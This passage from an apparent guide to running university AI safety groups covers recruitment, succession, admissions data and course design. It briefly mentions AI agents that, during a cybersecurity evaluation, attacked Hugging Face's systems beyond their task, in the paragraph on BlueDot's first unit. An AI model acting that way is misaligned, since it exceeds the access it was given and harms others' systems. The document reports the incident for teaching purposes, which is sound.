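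Some good organisers joined through personal contact rather than the formal route. Parv joined within a week of having dinner with Yixiong. Andrew joined through his friendship with Yixiong and a conversation with another member of the team. Inviting people personally is quick and often works, but a group that recruits only this way will tend to get its organisers' friends.

### Winning over faculty

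Professors can give a student group mentors and rooms, and some continuity because they stay when students leave. At UBC, Lucy and Josh went to networking events, used personal connections and emailed a few professors, but got little out of it. They had limited time and found no professor who clearly shared the group's concerns.

Georgia Tech's organisers had the same problem at first. Yixiong and Parv recall that no professors there were actively interested in AI safety. In 2024-25 the organisers ran a tabletop exercise for faculty and staff, in which players act out a scenario involving very advanced AI. It was one of the few activities that attracted senior professors, although they found the rules of the scenario ridiculous. The organisers also spoke at two university conferences, arguing at one of them against openly releasing the most powerful models. Someone later called that talk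 "provocative", but most listeners were receptive. By the summer, six student research projects were under way. Professors acted as mentors and experienced organisers managed the work, which left the professors with less to do than if they had supervised the students alone.

The following year, organisers met individually with about eight more professors. According to Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, these meetings led to several new projects, including one with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The group also got free use of a conference room. More than six faculty members verbally agreed to contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of computing gave the go-ahead. The centre still needs money and someone to run it, and the verbal promises can lapse when the students who obtained them graduate.

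Time probably explains part of the difference from UBC. Georgia Tech's organisers worked at it for two years, while Lucy and Josh had only one year as students. A new group can begin with small requests. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) suggests sending professors news of relevant grants or inviting them to give a talk, and visiting their office hours if they don't answer emails.

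### When the leaders leave

Students need a year or two to learn enough to lead a group well, and by then many are close to graduating. Some leave sooner, and Kairos reports that more people now drop out of university to work on AI risk directly. A group can also lose leaders because it succeeds. Parv, for example, is now chief of staff at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

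Penn's group was active until late 2024 and then lapsed. Hazem and galchen2, the two second-year students reviving it, don't explain why. Lack of interest seems an unlikely reason, at least today, since they describe AI as a very hot topic on campus, and the university has a research centre on trustworthy AI and an active effective altruism group. In August 2026 they were still trying to regain access to the old group's email, Slack workspace, club page and data. Someone who had kept the passwords could have spared them this work.

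The best evidence on handovers comes from effective altruism groups, which face the same problem. For *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession*, Antonio Azevedo interviewed organisers and drew on advice from mentors. He found that leaders often started looking for a successor too late, or assumed that a keen member would take over and never asked what that member wanted. Others picked a good successor but handed over too quickly. He recommends starting 12 to 18 months before leaving and passing on one responsibility at a time, so that by the final semester the old leader only advises. He also thinks leaders spend too much time on committee structures and too little working alongside their successors. Azevedo himself says these are informed guesses, and nobody has compared groups that followed the advice with groups that didn't.

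*10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession* describes how one founder handed over two effective altruism groups. In the first handover, the founder stuck with unsuitable candidates, communicated poorly and tried to control too much. The second went much more easily, after the founder had learned to recruit through several channels, be open about what the job involved and let the new leaders run the group.

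Lucy and Josh founded their group in their final year, so they could not have followed Azevedo's timetable, which would have required them to start looking for successors before the group's first event. They still handed over to people they considered capable. It probably helped that they had a team of 12, and that Lucy spent part of the year on a fellowship in London, so other members had to run individual programmes. They advise founders to talk privately with the most engaged members about taking over, and to have everyone on the team write down how to do their job before the year ends.

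Recruiting first-year students is another way to slow the turnover, because they can organise for several years. Yixiong and Parv recommended this, but also planned to spend less time training new undergraduates, because they thought the most serious dangers from AI might arrive before those students were ready to help. A group that expects to have only a few years may reasonably concentrate on graduate students, but it still needs someone to run it next September. *The Short Timelines Strategy* points out that finding a successor is much easier than reviving a group that has closed.

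### Signs of trouble, and how large a team to have

A student group can look healthy while becoming fragile. *The Short Timelines Strategy* lists several warning signs: individual leaders hold important information that nobody else has, the team keeps putting off documentation to run the next event, and students who want to help lead can't find out how to apply. Khire and colleagues add that core organisers in many groups know little about one another's interests and plans. At UBC, team meetings produced more good ideas than anyone had time to carry out, and only one person from the first course wanted to help teach the next. Both were signs that the group's activities were growing faster than the number of people available to run them.

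When this happens, recruiting more helpers may not solve the problem, because someone has to train them. Fast growth can also take a lot of work. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how one reading group of about 15 students became two large organisations in three months. Several organisers gave it most of their working time, and MIT's programmes still lost many participants, perhaps because they started too late in the semester. The organisers also felt that they had put too much into introductory teaching and neglected more experienced members. Most student groups have nobody who can work nearly full-time, so they should expect to grow more slowly.

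Khire and colleagues advise groups with limited resources to choose a few motivated people over many uninterested ones. They note that almost everyone from their group who has gone on to competitive research fellowships, or is likely to stay in the field, showed interest early. But the group also gives more time and introductions to people it considers promising, so their later success doesn't prove that the organisers picked the right people. *The Short Timelines Strategy* also favours small gatherings, because capable members attract others like them.

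But a group can't know in advance who its few committed people will be. The UBC group's founders recruited two of their core organisers from a crowd of more than 50. Georgia Tech's group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students in 2024-25, or a little over 100 participants. At the estimated rate of under 20%, at most about 25 of them would have become engaged members. It makes sense for most groups to open the first event and the introductory course to many people and keep the organising team small, adding someone only when an experienced organiser has time to work with them.

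Georgia Tech's organisers have also dropped activities that attracted people but didn't keep them. Of the about 40 people who joined its self-study groups for technical skills, only two still work with the student group, which now runs workshops of two or three hours instead. OAISI, a group in Oxford, advertised three regular activities in late 2025: a weekly dinner for researchers, a reading group that was already full and an evening for working on projects. A new leader could take over a programme of that size.

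## Reaching students and choosing whom to admit

Students join most of their clubs in the first weeks of the academic year, so groups do much of their recruiting then. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative advises other groups to be visible across campus in those weeks, with a stall at the club fair, posters, and messages on any mailing list that will carry them. Its organisers think they lose recruits through small mistakes. A broken QR code or a dinner that never arrives may put off a student who is weighing AI safety against a more familiar and prestigious career.

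### Channels and what they yield

The same organisers recommend measuring which channels work, though they don't say how many applicants came from each. A group can collect these numbers itself by asking applicants where they first heard of the course and what made them apply. The answers may differ, because someone may walk past a poster for weeks and then apply when a friend mentions the course. The group should also check who is still attending at the end of term, since the channel that brings the most applicants may not bring the ones who stay. This check matters most for paid online adverts, because clicking on one takes no commitment.

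Speaker events reach people who aren't ready to apply for anything. Georgia Tech's spring events had a median of about 45 people in the room and 10 online. The organisers value them partly because a newcomer can ask a question without signing up for a course. They don't report how many attendees later applied. Some talks on a single technical paper lost the audience, so the group now wants speakers who explain why the subject matters. It advises writing to speakers two or three months before an event and settling the venue about six weeks before. It has also become wary of socials without a clear purpose, after a joint event with another professional society led to no useful collaboration.

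Personal contact takes longer per person, but the organisers consider it the tool groups neglect most. Their leaders hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with new people, or 60 in a 15-week semester. The organisers credit such conversations with three of their best-known successes, including Parv and Glenn. But they picked these cases after the fact, and a fair estimate of how often the conversations work would also have to count those that led nowhere.

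Online media can reach people whom campus groups would not. In early 2021 the charity AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in the field. One of the people who ran the survey estimated, from the timing of the responses, that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. She gave this estimate in the comments on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, and added that a substantial fraction of respondents, which she remembered only as between 20% and 70%, had asked for help that already existed. Even the low end would mean that many people needed only to hear about a programme that was already running.

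### The rise in applications in 2026

News events helped outreach in 2026. While SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, many applicants to Kairos' programmes cited Claude Mythos and an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Kairos' staff also find that many more people now need no long explanation to grasp the danger of losing control of AI.

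Kairos reports that the number of strong applications rose more slowly than the total, so the average application got weaker. It doesn't say how many it considered strong. Even with well over 500 places, SPAR would have to turn most applicants away, and Kairos has had to automate much of its screening.

Interest in the most selective programmes was already growing, so news can't be the whole explanation. MATS, the full-time research fellowship, received 878 applications for one intake and 2,210 three intakes later, in summer 2026, according to its *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. AI tools have also made applications quicker to write, which could raise the number of applications faster than the number of seriously interested people. MATS reviewers seem to notice AI-written text, since applicants whose forms contained more of it tended to do worse.

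SPAR's figures are a poor guide for a student group planning its year. At Georgia Tech, applications to the introductory courses dropped by more than half between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, from 244 to 115. Nearly half of the drop came from non-students, who sent 67 applications in the autumn and six in the spring. The time of year and the reach of its advertising probably affect an ordinary group's application numbers more than the worldwide trend does.

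### What to say about the risk

Much of what organisers know about explaining AI risk comes from conversations with AI researchers. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports on interviews with 97 of them in early 2022. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented arguments for concern and discussed what the researcher thought of them. Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates found little that predicted who would be affected, apart from whether someone said during the interview that they had changed their mind.

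When Gates asked researchers whether they would work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), they wanted to know about projects close to their existing interests and skills. Gates concluded that outreach should offer concrete problems alongside the general argument. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives another reason to do this, which is that people can accept the argument about the danger and still see no reason to change what they work on. In that survey, 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

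The choice of reading matters too. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* reports a pilot in which 28 machine learning researchers rated several introductions to the subject. They preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers, and liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt most. They tended not to like two essays that are more philosophical and are popular in effective altruism. They complained about speculation, appeals to fear and a lack of empirical evidence.

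However, the pilot measured how much people liked and agreed with each piece and how informative they found it, but not whether it changed their minds. As one commenter pointed out, Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so they may have come first because they say little that anyone would dispute. The commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. Gates, whose talk was among the second-placed items, helped run the survey, and the respondents probably knew this.

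*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which reviews several of these studies, reports that researchers responded well to people who explained the risk without trying to convince them, took criticism seriously and shared published papers. Its author warns that none of the studies it covers was a randomised controlled study. Researchers who agree to spend an hour discussing AI risk may well be more open to it than those who don't.

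*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Readers found an extract by the AI researcher Stuart Russell the most convincing, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect much from improving a reading list.

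Tests on the public have found larger effects, but with weaker designs. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. That figure may be inflated, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the questioner hopes for. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

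That study was looking for messages that would mobilise the public, so a student group should not take it as a reason to advertise with jobs and children. A course on catastrophic risk needs people who want to study catastrophic risk. The group at the University of British Columbia described AI safety broadly, and most of the people it attracted wanted to discuss present-day harms. A message about jobs would probably fill more seats, but might attract people who feel misled once they learn what the course covers.

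Students also start from very different positions. In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and agreement was higher among those who had taken a computer science class in AI. Two years later, the audience at a Harvard book talk was far more worried even before the talk began. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed that audience before and after the event. Soares gave the talk, and Kestin followed with questions and counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

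Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This is what one would expect when people first hear a strong argument, but the survey had no comparison group and was taken straight after the talk. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. The people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which might worry a teacher because they had spent only an evening on the subject, with one main speaker.

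None of these studies followed people into a career. The closest experiment on young people is *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026), which surveyed school pupils before and after a one-day workshop on AI in general. Pupils reported knowing more, and their interest in careers in AI, computer science and engineering rose slightly. The authors doubted that a single day could change anyone's long-term plans. The strongest sign that a conversation can affect behaviour is Gates's 15% who did something new at work, but those people were already AI researchers and could start a new project without changing jobs. A first talk or a good reading may persuade a student to come to a second meeting, but organisers shouldn't count on more than that.

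### How Georgia Tech filled its places

A group has to decide how many applicants it can teach. An applicant's chances can depend a lot on when they apply, as with Georgia Tech's two introductory courses.

| Course and term | Applied | Admitted | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn 2025 | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Technical, spring 2026 | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Policy, autumn 2025 | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
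| Policy, spring 2026 | 27 | 21 | 78% |

The policy course admitted almost the same number of people each term, but its admission rate more than tripled because far fewer applied. Across both courses, the group admitted about 80 people in the autumn and 89 in the spring, while the overall rate rose from 33% to 77%. Nearly all of that rise came from lower demand, since admitting 89 people in the autumn would have raised the rate to only 36%.

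The shortage of places on the technical course affected undergraduates most. In the autumn the group admitted 18 of 67 undergraduates (27%) and 18 of 34 master's students (53%). By spring it was admitting 76% of both. The organisers may have preferred older students when places were short, or the older students may have written better applications. Either way, an undergraduate rejected in October would have had a good chance in January with the same application. Groups whose admission rates are likely to rise like this should tell rejected applicants that they may have a better chance next time.

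Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative says it missed several great applicants in the autumn for lack of capacity, and may have missed others in the spring. It recommends running more cohorts if there are promising applicants to fill them. Teaching online is one way to do this, and 47 of the 80 people admitted in the autumn took the course online. But the group now gives priority to in-person cohorts because it finds people easier to keep engaged in them. It also suggests starting a technical cohort with 10 to 12 people, since about half leave and discussion works best with five or six. This lets a group admit more applicants without finding more facilitators, but if everyone stays, the cohort will be too big for a good discussion.

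### How well early judgements predict later work

If organisers could reliably tell who would go on to do good work, turning people away would do little harm. One senior AI safety researcher tested their own judgement by listing 60 people who were junior and already motivated by AI safety when the researcher first met them. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at that time, on a ten-point scale, and then rated how promising they seemed now, often after looking up what they had done since. The results appear anonymously in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*.

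On average the ratings rose by just 0.05 points, so the researcher had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the standard deviation of the change was 1.37 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the ratings rose or fell by more than that, which is a lot when most of them lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

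The researcher didn't take these numbers too seriously, and readers have reason to be cautious too. Both ratings come from the same exercise, so the first impressions were recalled from memory, and knowing how people turned out could easily have made those impressions seem more accurate than they were. The exercise also covers only one person's judgement of people who had already decided that they cared. An organiser reading a first-year student's form has much less to go on.

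The same post describes the experience of Beth Barnes, who was then running the evaluations project that became METR. She had never reached the interview stage for an internship at a big technology company, and thought she had probably missed the usual threshold on the coding test for a machine learning bootcamp. She got into the bootcamp anyway, and found while coding in pairs that she wasn't much slower than people with strong reputations. As a manager, she has since felt very uncertain about most of her hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. Her case shows that a single test can miss someone very capable, though one case isn't enough to tell how often selectors make mistakes.

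Yale's effective altruism group found practically no relationship between participants' interview scores and their later engagement. It had long advised other groups to be selective, and used to interview applicants, score them and admit roughly the top 15. Its organisers then noticed that some people who had barely got in had become extremely engaged. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* ranks the participants in four cohorts from 2019 and 2020 by later engagement, from those who dropped out to those who became the group's president, and compares this ranking with their interview scores. The correlations for the four cohorts, on a scale from -1 to 1, were -0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and -0.07.

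But no ranking included more than 17 people, so the study could not rule out a strong relationship. For autumn 2019, the 95% confidence interval ran from -0.37 to 0.69. Commenters also objected that the group had scores and outcomes only for people it had admitted. One compared this to professional basketball, where height is a poor guide to pay even though teams are right to choose tall players. Interviews might likewise be good at keeping out unsuitable people and still fail to rank the rest.

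The organisers replied that the objection applied less to the two spring cohorts, where they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. They added that interviews took a lot of time and could introduce bias, and that two years of data had shown no evidence of a benefit. These are good reasons for a volunteer group to stop scoring interviews, but they aren't evidence that the scores were useless, and the organisers didn't claim they were.

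MATS has much more data and much stronger competition for places. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, it had 2,203 applicants, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* An AI model screened out those who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. MATS then used AI-graded scores for research, technical and personal skills to cut the pool to 804. Mentors reviewed these and ranked 189, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of applicants.

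MATS (2026) compared information about applicants to earlier intakes with the ratings mentors later gave them. Scores on a standard coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings of those admitted. This held for three intakes in a row, and the analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. However, the test may have kept out people who would have struggled, and ratings of admitted applicants can't show whether it did. MATS would learn more by admitting some applicants with low test scores but otherwise strong applications and seeing how they did.

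Combining all the information on the application form helped predict mentors' ratings of fellows, but not consistently. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in one intake, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. Each figure is based on 55 to 67 fellows. Past publications were the most consistent predictor. The paper concludes that applications can probably be used to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork.

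The mentors' ratings are imperfect too. Mentors scored fellows on several qualities, but the scores were so closely correlated that they mostly measured a single overall impression. Some of the unexplained variation must therefore come from the mentors. A fellow's progress also depends on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor get along, which an application form can't show.

### Open or selective admission

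A selective course has some advantages. Yale's organisers found that people who rarely turn up or do the reading can set a bad example for others, and that those who know someone else wanted their place tend to take the course more seriously. Members of a smaller cohort get more attention from the organisers and become friends more easily. A small course also needs only a few facilitators, so a group can choose the ones it trusts most.

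After their analysis, however, the organisers decided that these benefits mattered less than the people they might be losing. They also thought they could keep most of the benefits without rejecting many people. An application and an interview still made the course feel serious, and people who couldn't commit would withdraw on their own if the interviewer was clear about how much time the course took. The group recruited six facilitators, which gave it room for 30 participants. Some of the facilitators had taken the course only the term before. The group planned to admit everyone who completed the application, came to the interview, had the time and didn't seem plainly opposed to the subject.

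Anyone who met that standard but couldn't be given a place for lack of room would be guaranteed one in a later term if they applied again. Students about to graduate had priority because they had no later term, followed by first-years, who were still choosing their activities and degree subjects. This seems fairer than deciding which of two similar 19-year-olds has more potential. It also does little harm, since several people had already taken up such offers and most of the others would lose only a few months.

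Some groups tried to select keen participants by using a long application. This puts off people who aren't serious, but it also puts off busy people who don't yet know whether they are interested, and who may be the people a group wants to meet. Commenters on the Yale study added that a course that admits only the keenest applicants may have excellent attendance but little effect, because most of its participants would have become involved anyway. One organiser who had used a long form to prevent dropouts decided to shorten it after reading these comments.

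For an introductory course, admitting everyone who meets a low minimum standard is the better default. An extra place takes few resources, there is only weak evidence that organisers can pick the right people, and a student rejected by mistake may have no further contact with the subject. Research fellowships have to be more selective, because each place takes up a good deal of a mentor's time and an unprepared participant may get little out of it. Their organisers can still tell applicants that the ranking is rough and encourage those who narrowly missed out to try again. At MATS, returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them get through the early stages.

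A group that wants open admission may still not have enough facilitators. Georgia Tech's group turned away 164 people in autumn 2025, and would have needed about 20 more cohorts of the size it recommends to admit them all. It could instead have referred most of them to BlueDot Impact's online courses and kept a few spring places for them. When a group has more suitable applicants than places and no good reason to prefer one to another, drawing lots would be quicker than another round of interviews and leave less room for bias. The applicants who weren't drawn would also be a fair comparison group for anyone who later wants to measure the course's effects.

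## Teaching the introductory course

Most introductory courses last five to eight weeks. Those run by BlueDot Impact and the student groups cover many of the same topics but require very different amounts of work between meetings.

### A typical course, week by week

BlueDot recommends its general course, *AGI Strategy*, to most newcomers. The course is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. It takes 25 hours, over either five weeks or five days. The format is similar to the technical course's, with three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video discussion for each of the five units.

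The first unit covers the competition to build AGI and what is at stake. One of its lessons, BlueDot's *Responding to the Hugging Face incident*, is about an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The agents were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation, and the attack was not part of their task. Participants read about the attack for 35 minutes and choose one of four roles: an AI company executive, a government official, an AI researcher or a representative of the public. They write down what the incident means for that person, where their power comes from and what they would do next, and then discuss it in that role. The roles probably help participants who know little about AI, since they can still say something about what a government official might want.

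The second unit of BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* covers what drives AI progress and how it could speed up. The third covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. In the fourth, participants compare strategies for dealing with these dangers, including slowing development, and examine objections before writing their own assessment. In the fifth, they choose an area, study it in more depth and plan what to do next. They can turn the plan into a one-page summary.

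The course has no research project. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* is a sprint that follows the technical course. Participants work for 25 hours and report to an expert and about eight peers in a one-hour call each week. In the five-week round of January 2026, Ivan Wiryadi took an existing method that detects high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activity and tested it on text translated into Indonesian, where it worked almost as well as before. This is a realistic size for a first project, because someone else had already built the method and most of the test data.

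BlueDot rewrites its courses often. An earlier 2026 version of its *AGI Strategy* course had a different third unit, in which participants could choose among power concentration, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. Preparation took from 45 minutes for pandemics to 85 for gradual disempowerment. A student group that copied that version would have had an outdated syllabus within months.

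### What student groups borrow and change

MIT AI Alignment, a student group, combines most of what BlueDot teaches in several courses into one. Its spring 2026 syllabus, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), covers eight weeks, and experienced teaching assistants lead the discussions.

| Week | BlueDot, *AGI Strategy* | MIT AI Alignment, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competition to build AGI | Where AI is heading, and how fast |
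| 2 | What drives AI progress | Outer alignment |
| 3 | Ways AI could cause harm | Inner alignment |
| 4 | Strategies and objections | Threats, from power-seeking AI to bioterrorism |
| 5 | Choosing an area and making a plan | Control and scalable oversight |
| 6 | | Interpretability and evaluations |
| 7 | | Governance and liability |
| 8 | | Research and careers |

Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system a training goal that matches what its designers want. Inner alignment is the problem that the system may learn a different goal anyway, or only pretend to share the one it was given. Scalable oversight means supervising AI whose work is too hard for people to check directly, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

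MIT's students therefore study technical reasons why AI might misbehave before the wider threats, whereas BlueDot's participants learn about the threats first and do most of the technical work in another course. BlueDot also has a separate governance course, *Frontier AI Governance*, which takes about 40 hours, while MIT's group gives governance one week. BlueDot's strategy, technical and governance courses take about 95 hours in total.

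Other groups borrow more directly. TAISI (2025), a group in Toronto, told students that its eight-week syllabus was almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment course. At Berkeley, BASIS adapted its policy syllabus from the one used at Harvard and listed how many minutes each reading should take. In Columbia AI Alignment Club's *AI Governance Policy Fellowship* (2025), each facilitator adjusted the curriculum to suit their strengths. This should improve discussions, but two students in the same programme may learn different things.

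Organisers disagree about how much to change BlueDot's materials. *AI Safety University Organizing* summarises the views of organisers from 13 groups and includes a poll of about 15 people at a workshop. Most thought the materials were a strong base, but on whether groups should avoid changing them much, 6.5 agreed and 6 disagreed (some people split their votes). They also tended to favour courses of about seven weeks, though some wanted shorter ones, to waste less effort on people who would leave.

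Only 2.5 organisers in the poll thought an introductory course should include hands-on work such as writing code, and 7 disagreed. One reason was that few students finished coding exercises at home. Some groups make practical work optional instead. In the *AI Safety Fellowship* run by Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, participants could finish with a project of their own, anything from a blog post to a workshop paper.

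### Reading before or during the meeting

The largest difference between BlueDot and many student groups is that BlueDot sets homework. MIT's group sets none, apart from self-paced material on machine learning. At Brown, BAIST (2025) planned about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion within each weekly meeting of its policy course. BAIST (2024) used the same format for an eight-week technical course.

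Organisers in the poll favoured reading during the meeting by nine votes to two, the strongest agreement in the poll on any disputed question about teaching. They said that many students don't read properly at home, and that people discuss a text better when everyone has just read it. They also recommended printing the readings so that students can write on them and aren't tempted to switch browser tabs. The preference for reading in the meeting is the opinion of only a few organisers, and they didn't test it.

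At Georgia Tech, too, many participants in 2025-26 stopped coming or stopped doing the reading, while others were extremely engaged. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative is now considering moving the reading back into the meeting and making each meeting longer. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, most participants did the reading but almost none did the exercises, according to an organiser who commented on the 13-group summary. That group now splits up at the start of each meeting, so that those who prepared can discuss open questions while the rest get a short summary.

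Having students read during meetings limits how much a course can cover. Eight two-hour meetings like Brown's give a student about eight hours of reading and eight of discussion. BlueDot's five-week course has ten hours of discussion, plus 15 hours of preparation in which participants can read and write.

BlueDot can insist on preparation partly because it runs many groups at different times. Chris Strahle, who facilitates for BlueDot, reminds participants two days before each session and asks anyone who hasn't prepared to move to a different session. He used to let unprepared participants sit in silently, but found that this still disrupted the discussion and they often came unprepared the next time too. A student group that meets once a week can't offer another session, so anyone sent away would miss the topic.

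In April 2026, BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of applicants to its strategy course and about 75% of applicants to its governance course. It looked for people who had already begun to act, and used the application to judge how they would contribute to a discussion. A student group that takes on curious beginners should not expect as much effort from them as BlueDot expects from its participants, even if it uses the same readings. For most student groups, it is safer to have participants read during the session and to offer longer texts to those who want them.

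### Strategy or technical papers first

Students can finish a course able to describe several safety techniques without understanding what they are for, as happened in BlueDot's 2024 alignment course. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks or misunderstood which work BlueDot considered important. Jones attributes much of this to the second session, which introduced alignment and had the lowest-rated materials.

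A volunteer in Christchurch, New Zealand, had a similar experience teaching BlueDot's materials to about nine people a week, most of them computer science students. Many had joined out of a general interest in AI. *I made an AI safety fellowship*, the volunteer's account, suggests that BlueDot could spend little time on the reasons for concern because the people who signed up with it already knew them. It recommends spending the whole first week on why the subject matters.

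Georgia Tech's organisers now plan to spend more time on strategy and motivation and less on technical papers. BlueDot teaches strategy before technical work. In April 2026 its governance course required the strategy course or equivalent knowledge, but it now requires no previous course.

But technical material can also be what students like most. Participants in BlueDot's June 2024 course rated the session on interpretability highest, although it also drew the most complaints about difficulty, and several suggested splitting it in two. In Christchurch, some students got the most from a video in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy builds a small language model from scratch. A course for computer science students could therefore explain the dangers in the first week and give them a concrete technical problem in the second. A policy course has less need for a technical problem so early.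 Nobody has compared the same course taught in the two orders, so a group with several cohorts could usefully try both.

### Who leads the discussion, and where

In 2022, BlueDot struggled to find enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people it knew. It later began hiring Teaching Fellows, who work at least half-time and each lead five to ten groups. BlueDot has candidates lead a mock discussion and trains those it chooses. Fellows also improve by teaching the same material repeatedly, which a student who leads one group a term can't do.

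Strahle's routine is an example of how a practised facilitator works. Before the session he writes his own answers to the exercises, so that he can challenge a weak answer without judging it on the spot. Participants write down what they learned and what they still want to know, and they open the session by commenting on one another's notes. When the group splits into breakout rooms, he moves between them with his microphone off. If someone talks for more than a minute or two, he raises his hand, and if that doesn't work, he sums up the point and calls on the next person. He explains these rules in the first session so that nobody takes an interruption personally.

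A volunteer can learn most of this. BlueDot has also shared its lesson plans in *Template Session Plans* (June 2024), which includes activities for every session of its alignment course and a contact for suggestions from outside groups. In one kind of activity, each participant learns a topic and teaches it to the others. BlueDot's participants liked this, though a few found that these plans and similar ones reused the same activities too often.

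Volunteers have more trouble answering technical questions well and finding time for the course. The volunteer in Christchurch put about 150 hours into an eight-week course, or nearly 17 hours for each regular participant, and had not felt ready at the start. Much of that work was first-time preparation, so a second run should take less. AISST, Harvard's student group, chooses older undergraduates and graduate students with research experience in AI safety to facilitate its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*.

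Harvard's cohorts meet in person for two hours, with lunch or dinner provided. BlueDot teaches mainly online, which lets it match people across time zones and move them when their plans change. In its March 2024 alignment course, participants made 1,052 requests to switch cohorts. A student group can't offer that flexibility, but its members can keep talking after the meeting and run into one another during the week. Georgia Tech's group now favours in-person cohorts but doesn't publish separate attendance figures for its online ones.

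Participants don't always speak openly when they meet in person. In Christchurch, people tended to stay with their friends, which made them less willing to share views they were unsure of. The volunteer thought a pizza evening at the start would have helped. Georgia Tech plans something similar, with an organiser taking each cohort to a coffee shop between the second and third sessions.

### How many finish, and how many to admit

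Georgia Tech's figures are recent and come from an ordinary student-run course. In 2025-26, its technical cohorts ended at about 50% of their starting size and its policy cohorts at about 85%. If all 169 people admitted had started, roughly 100 would still have been attending at the end. The organisers call the rates rough and don't explain the gap. The technical material may have been harder, or the policy course may have attracted people with a clearer reason to take it.

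BlueDot's detailed figures are older. In June 2024, 67% of participants attended the eighth session of the alignment course, compared with 71% in March. Jones thought adding an extra week might have caused the drop. Half of the participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March and 17% in February 2023. BlueDot's judges rated 56% of the projects as high quality, so 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project, up from 15% in March.

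Several changes to the project phase could explain the improvement. BlueDot kept people with the same group, gave them templates for the proposal and the write-up, set weekly goals and showed them examples of good projects. Because it made these changes together, nobody can tell which mattered, but a student group could copy all of them with little effort. Some participants still thought 20 hours was too short for a substantial project. These results are also weak evidence about BlueDot's present courses, which are shorter and have no built-in project.

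Formal credit may also keep people involved. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a general AI course at the University of Texas. Among those who took it for a grade, 87% reported engaging with more than half of the material, compared with 63% of those who attended without a grade. The two groups probably differed in other ways, such as how much free time they had, so the grade may not account for the whole difference.

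A technical course that loses half its members needs 12 people at the first meeting to end with six, the upper end of what Georgia Tech's group recommends. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that 93% of confirmed participants attended their first session. At that rate, 13 people need to confirm for about 12 to attend. With eight confirmed places, a policy course that keeps 85% of its members would start with about seven people and end with about six.

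These are averages, and a single cohort can end up larger or smaller. If each of the 12 people has an even chance of staying, regardless of what the others do, the chance of finishing with exactly five or six is only about 42%. There is a 19% chance of finishing with four or fewer, and the same chance of eight or more. Real cohorts probably vary more, because people have less reason to keep coming once several others have left. A group with two technical cohorts should schedule them at the same time if it has the rooms, so that it can merge them without anyone changing plans.

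### How BlueDot changed its operation

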